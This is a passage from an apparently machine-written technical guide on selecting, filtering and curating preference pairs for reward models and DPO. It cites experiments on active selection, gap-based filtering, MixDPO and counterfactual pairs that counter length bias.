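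Active selection did help in one fragile case, when Oh and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B for harmlessness with one of the judges. Random selection lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9 across runs), while active selection left them unchanged. Some policies in their experiments won over 90% of comparisons but lost more than 10 points on those benchmarks, so a team should track general ability as well as win rate, however it picks pairs.

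Other recent methods make the choice depend more closely on the data already collected. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty, and reports gains in reward accuracy and best-of-N performance. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) adds a bonus for answers in regions where past data leave high uncertainty, so that the policy doesn't abandon them too early.

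None of the three measured comparisons used human raters. A team can test active selection with its own raters by having them compare a random pair of responses for half of the next 2,000 prompts and an actively selected pair for the other half, then training one model on each half.

### Labelling the current policy's answers

Random pairs can also improve coverage if the current policy generates the answers, as in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of PPO. Asghari and colleagues tested this at dataset sizes up to 200,000. In their periodic version, the latest policy generated new answers after every 25,600 labels, and they then retrained both models from their starting points on everything collected so far. This version did much better than the offline baseline. The two train in much the same way and differ mainly in which answers the rater saw, so the comparison is the paper's clearest evidence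 for the value of coverage. The periodic version is also more practical with human raters, who can't easily wait for a model update after every 64 labels.

Covering a new domain requires prompts from that domain, not just new answers to old prompts. Pseudo-labelling is a fallback where no raters are available. Raters may also need more time per label in later rounds, since Wen and colleagues found that tuned answers can be harder to judge.

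### Which pairs to keep

A team with enough labels can also discard some. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality. The ordinary loss treats every label as certain, which is far less accurate for a pair on which 55% of raters agree than for one on which 95% do.

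Researchers trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, used it to measure the gap between the scores of the two answers in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then tuned policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare 512 answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
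| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Lin and colleagues tried subsets from 40% upwards and report the best result for each method, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset. Even so, the gains on the two larger models are well outside sampling error. With DPO on Llama 2 7B, the filter raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. Keeping 50% to 60% of the pairs generally worked best. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about the same with and without the filter, so a learning curve of accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

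Part of the gain may come from removing bad labels. In a sample of 512 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained only on the smallest-gap pairs were less than 50% accurate.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding pairs whose answers have similar ratings. They agree that models learn little from these pairs through DPO. When they trained on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, results got worse as the gap between the answers' ratings shrank. Their method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO only to pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest, and then uses the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer.

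With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%. SelectiveDPO, which uses a different measure of difficulty and discards the difficult pairs, reached 8.9%. On the 7,000-pair Argilla dataset, MixDPO scored 9.2% and DPO 2.9%. MixDPO's results on Arena-Hard are less convincing, as the Llama model's win rate fell from 20.4% with DPO to 16.6%.

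The method is also sensitive to how much preference data the team moves into the supervised stage. When Pang and colleagues moved about half of UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference tuning.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Supervised fine-tuning uses the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one, so MixDPO benefits from good answers rather than from close comparisons. Neither result shows that DPO should train on near-ties. A sensible compromise is to drop the comparison when the gap between the two answers is very small, but keep the preferred answer if it is good enough to imitate.

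Filtering by gap reduces coverage. It can leave only the obvious contrasts that Zhao warns about, and Lin and colleagues attribute the drop below 50% to an overly simple preference. It can also strengthen a bias, because a reward model that scores long answers higher will produce a large gap wherever lengths differ.

### Curating hundreds of thousands of pairs

In a very large dataset, most of the pairs may not improve the results. In Lin and colleagues' test with Llama 2 7B, a random 40% of HH-RLHF worked as well as the full set, so the dataset was abundant for that test by the definition based on doubling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found the same at a larger scale, where adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't help but adding curated pairs did.

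A team can curate with the proxy and twin from the diagnostic protocol. Each scores the pairs that the other trained on, because a model that has memorised a label will report a large gap whether or not the label is right. The scores divide the dataset into three parts:

- **Clear agreement:** the model strongly prefers the answer that the rater chose. The team keeps these pairs.
- **Clear disagreement:** the model strongly prefers the other answer. A better-informed rater should check a sample. If most labels are wrong, swapping them may be worthwhile, as it was for *Skywork-Reward-V2*.
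- **Near-ties:** the team drops the comparison or uses the preferred answer for supervised tuning.

Filtering should keep the share of each prompt type fixed, as Lin and colleagues did for helpful and harmless pairs. Otherwise the filter may remove most of a difficult domain. The important comparison is between the curated set, a random set of the same size and the full dataset.

Careful curation can also beat active selection. Melikidze and colleagues found that a Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs, curated for reward modelling, gave better reward models than any of their selection rules on the same prompts. For DPO, however, the pairs DeltaUCB chose were better than the original pairs on all four prompt collections, the largest of which had 272,000 prompts.

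### Pairs that contradict a habit

If a model trained on biased labels curates the data, the bias will remain. Removing it requires pairs in which the raters' bias favours the worse answer. A counterfactual pair changes one feature of an answer and keeps the rest, for example by padding it without adding content. An adversarial pair combines a good answer with a bad one that the current reward model scores higher.

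Adding too many such pairs can reverse the length bias. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 comparisons between equally good answers, and raters chose the longer one in 6,000. Adding 2,000 counterfactual pairs in which the shorter answer always wins gives each side 6,000 wins and reduces the length bonus to zero. Adding 4,000 instead makes the bonus −0.29. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model that writes long and short answers equally often, the share of long answers would fall from 98% with no added pairs to 5% with 4,000. A similar overcorrection may have occurred in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise padded correct answers.

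A safer design is to label half the counterfactual pairs in favour of each version. This can't reverse the bias, but it reduces it slowly. Adding 10,000 such pairs lowers the bonus only from 0.41 to 0.20, and adding 90,000 lowers it to 0.04. In practice, a team won't know how many of its pairs are equally good, so it should add counterfactual pairs in small batches and measure the bonus on separate test pairs after each batch.

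Adversarial pairs need balance too, for the same reason as the items in PreferenceHack. Half should pair an accurate short answer with an inaccurate long one, and half should pair an accurate long answer with an inaccurate short one. This teaches the reward model that accuracy outweighs length, though it may still use length to choose between two accurate answers. Every highly optimised answer that the independent source rejects in the diagnostic protocol can be used as the losing answer in a new pair.

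Tan and colleagues' experiments on persuasion support balancing the preference pairs at several dataset sizes. When a task has checkable answers, scoring them with a program avoids the raters' habits.

### First steps at four sizes

The table is a judgement based on this evidence, and nobody appears to have tested its rows against one another. A diagnosis of the actual problem should override the table, because a dataset of 5,000 pairs can have a strong length bias, and one of 500,000 can have too few pairs for a rare kind of prompt.

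| Pairs | What to do first | Where the next labels should go |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | Start from a model already tuned on preferences. Fine-tune on the preferred answers, and keep a short DPO run only if it beats that. | New prompts, one pair each, with clearly different answers |
| About 5,000 | Plot a learning curve. Compare plain DPO with DPO plus a supervised term, and stop at the best checkpoint. | New prompts in the intended domain, with answers from several models and large predicted gaps |
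| About 50,000 | Train a proxy and a twin, and find how far the policy can move before raters stop preferring its answers. Try a lower bound if the two disagree. | The current policy's own answers, in several rounds |
| About 500,000 | Compare a curated half with a random half and the full set. Have an independent source check the most optimised answers. | Balanced counterfactual and adversarial pairs, and expert labels where users and experts disagree |
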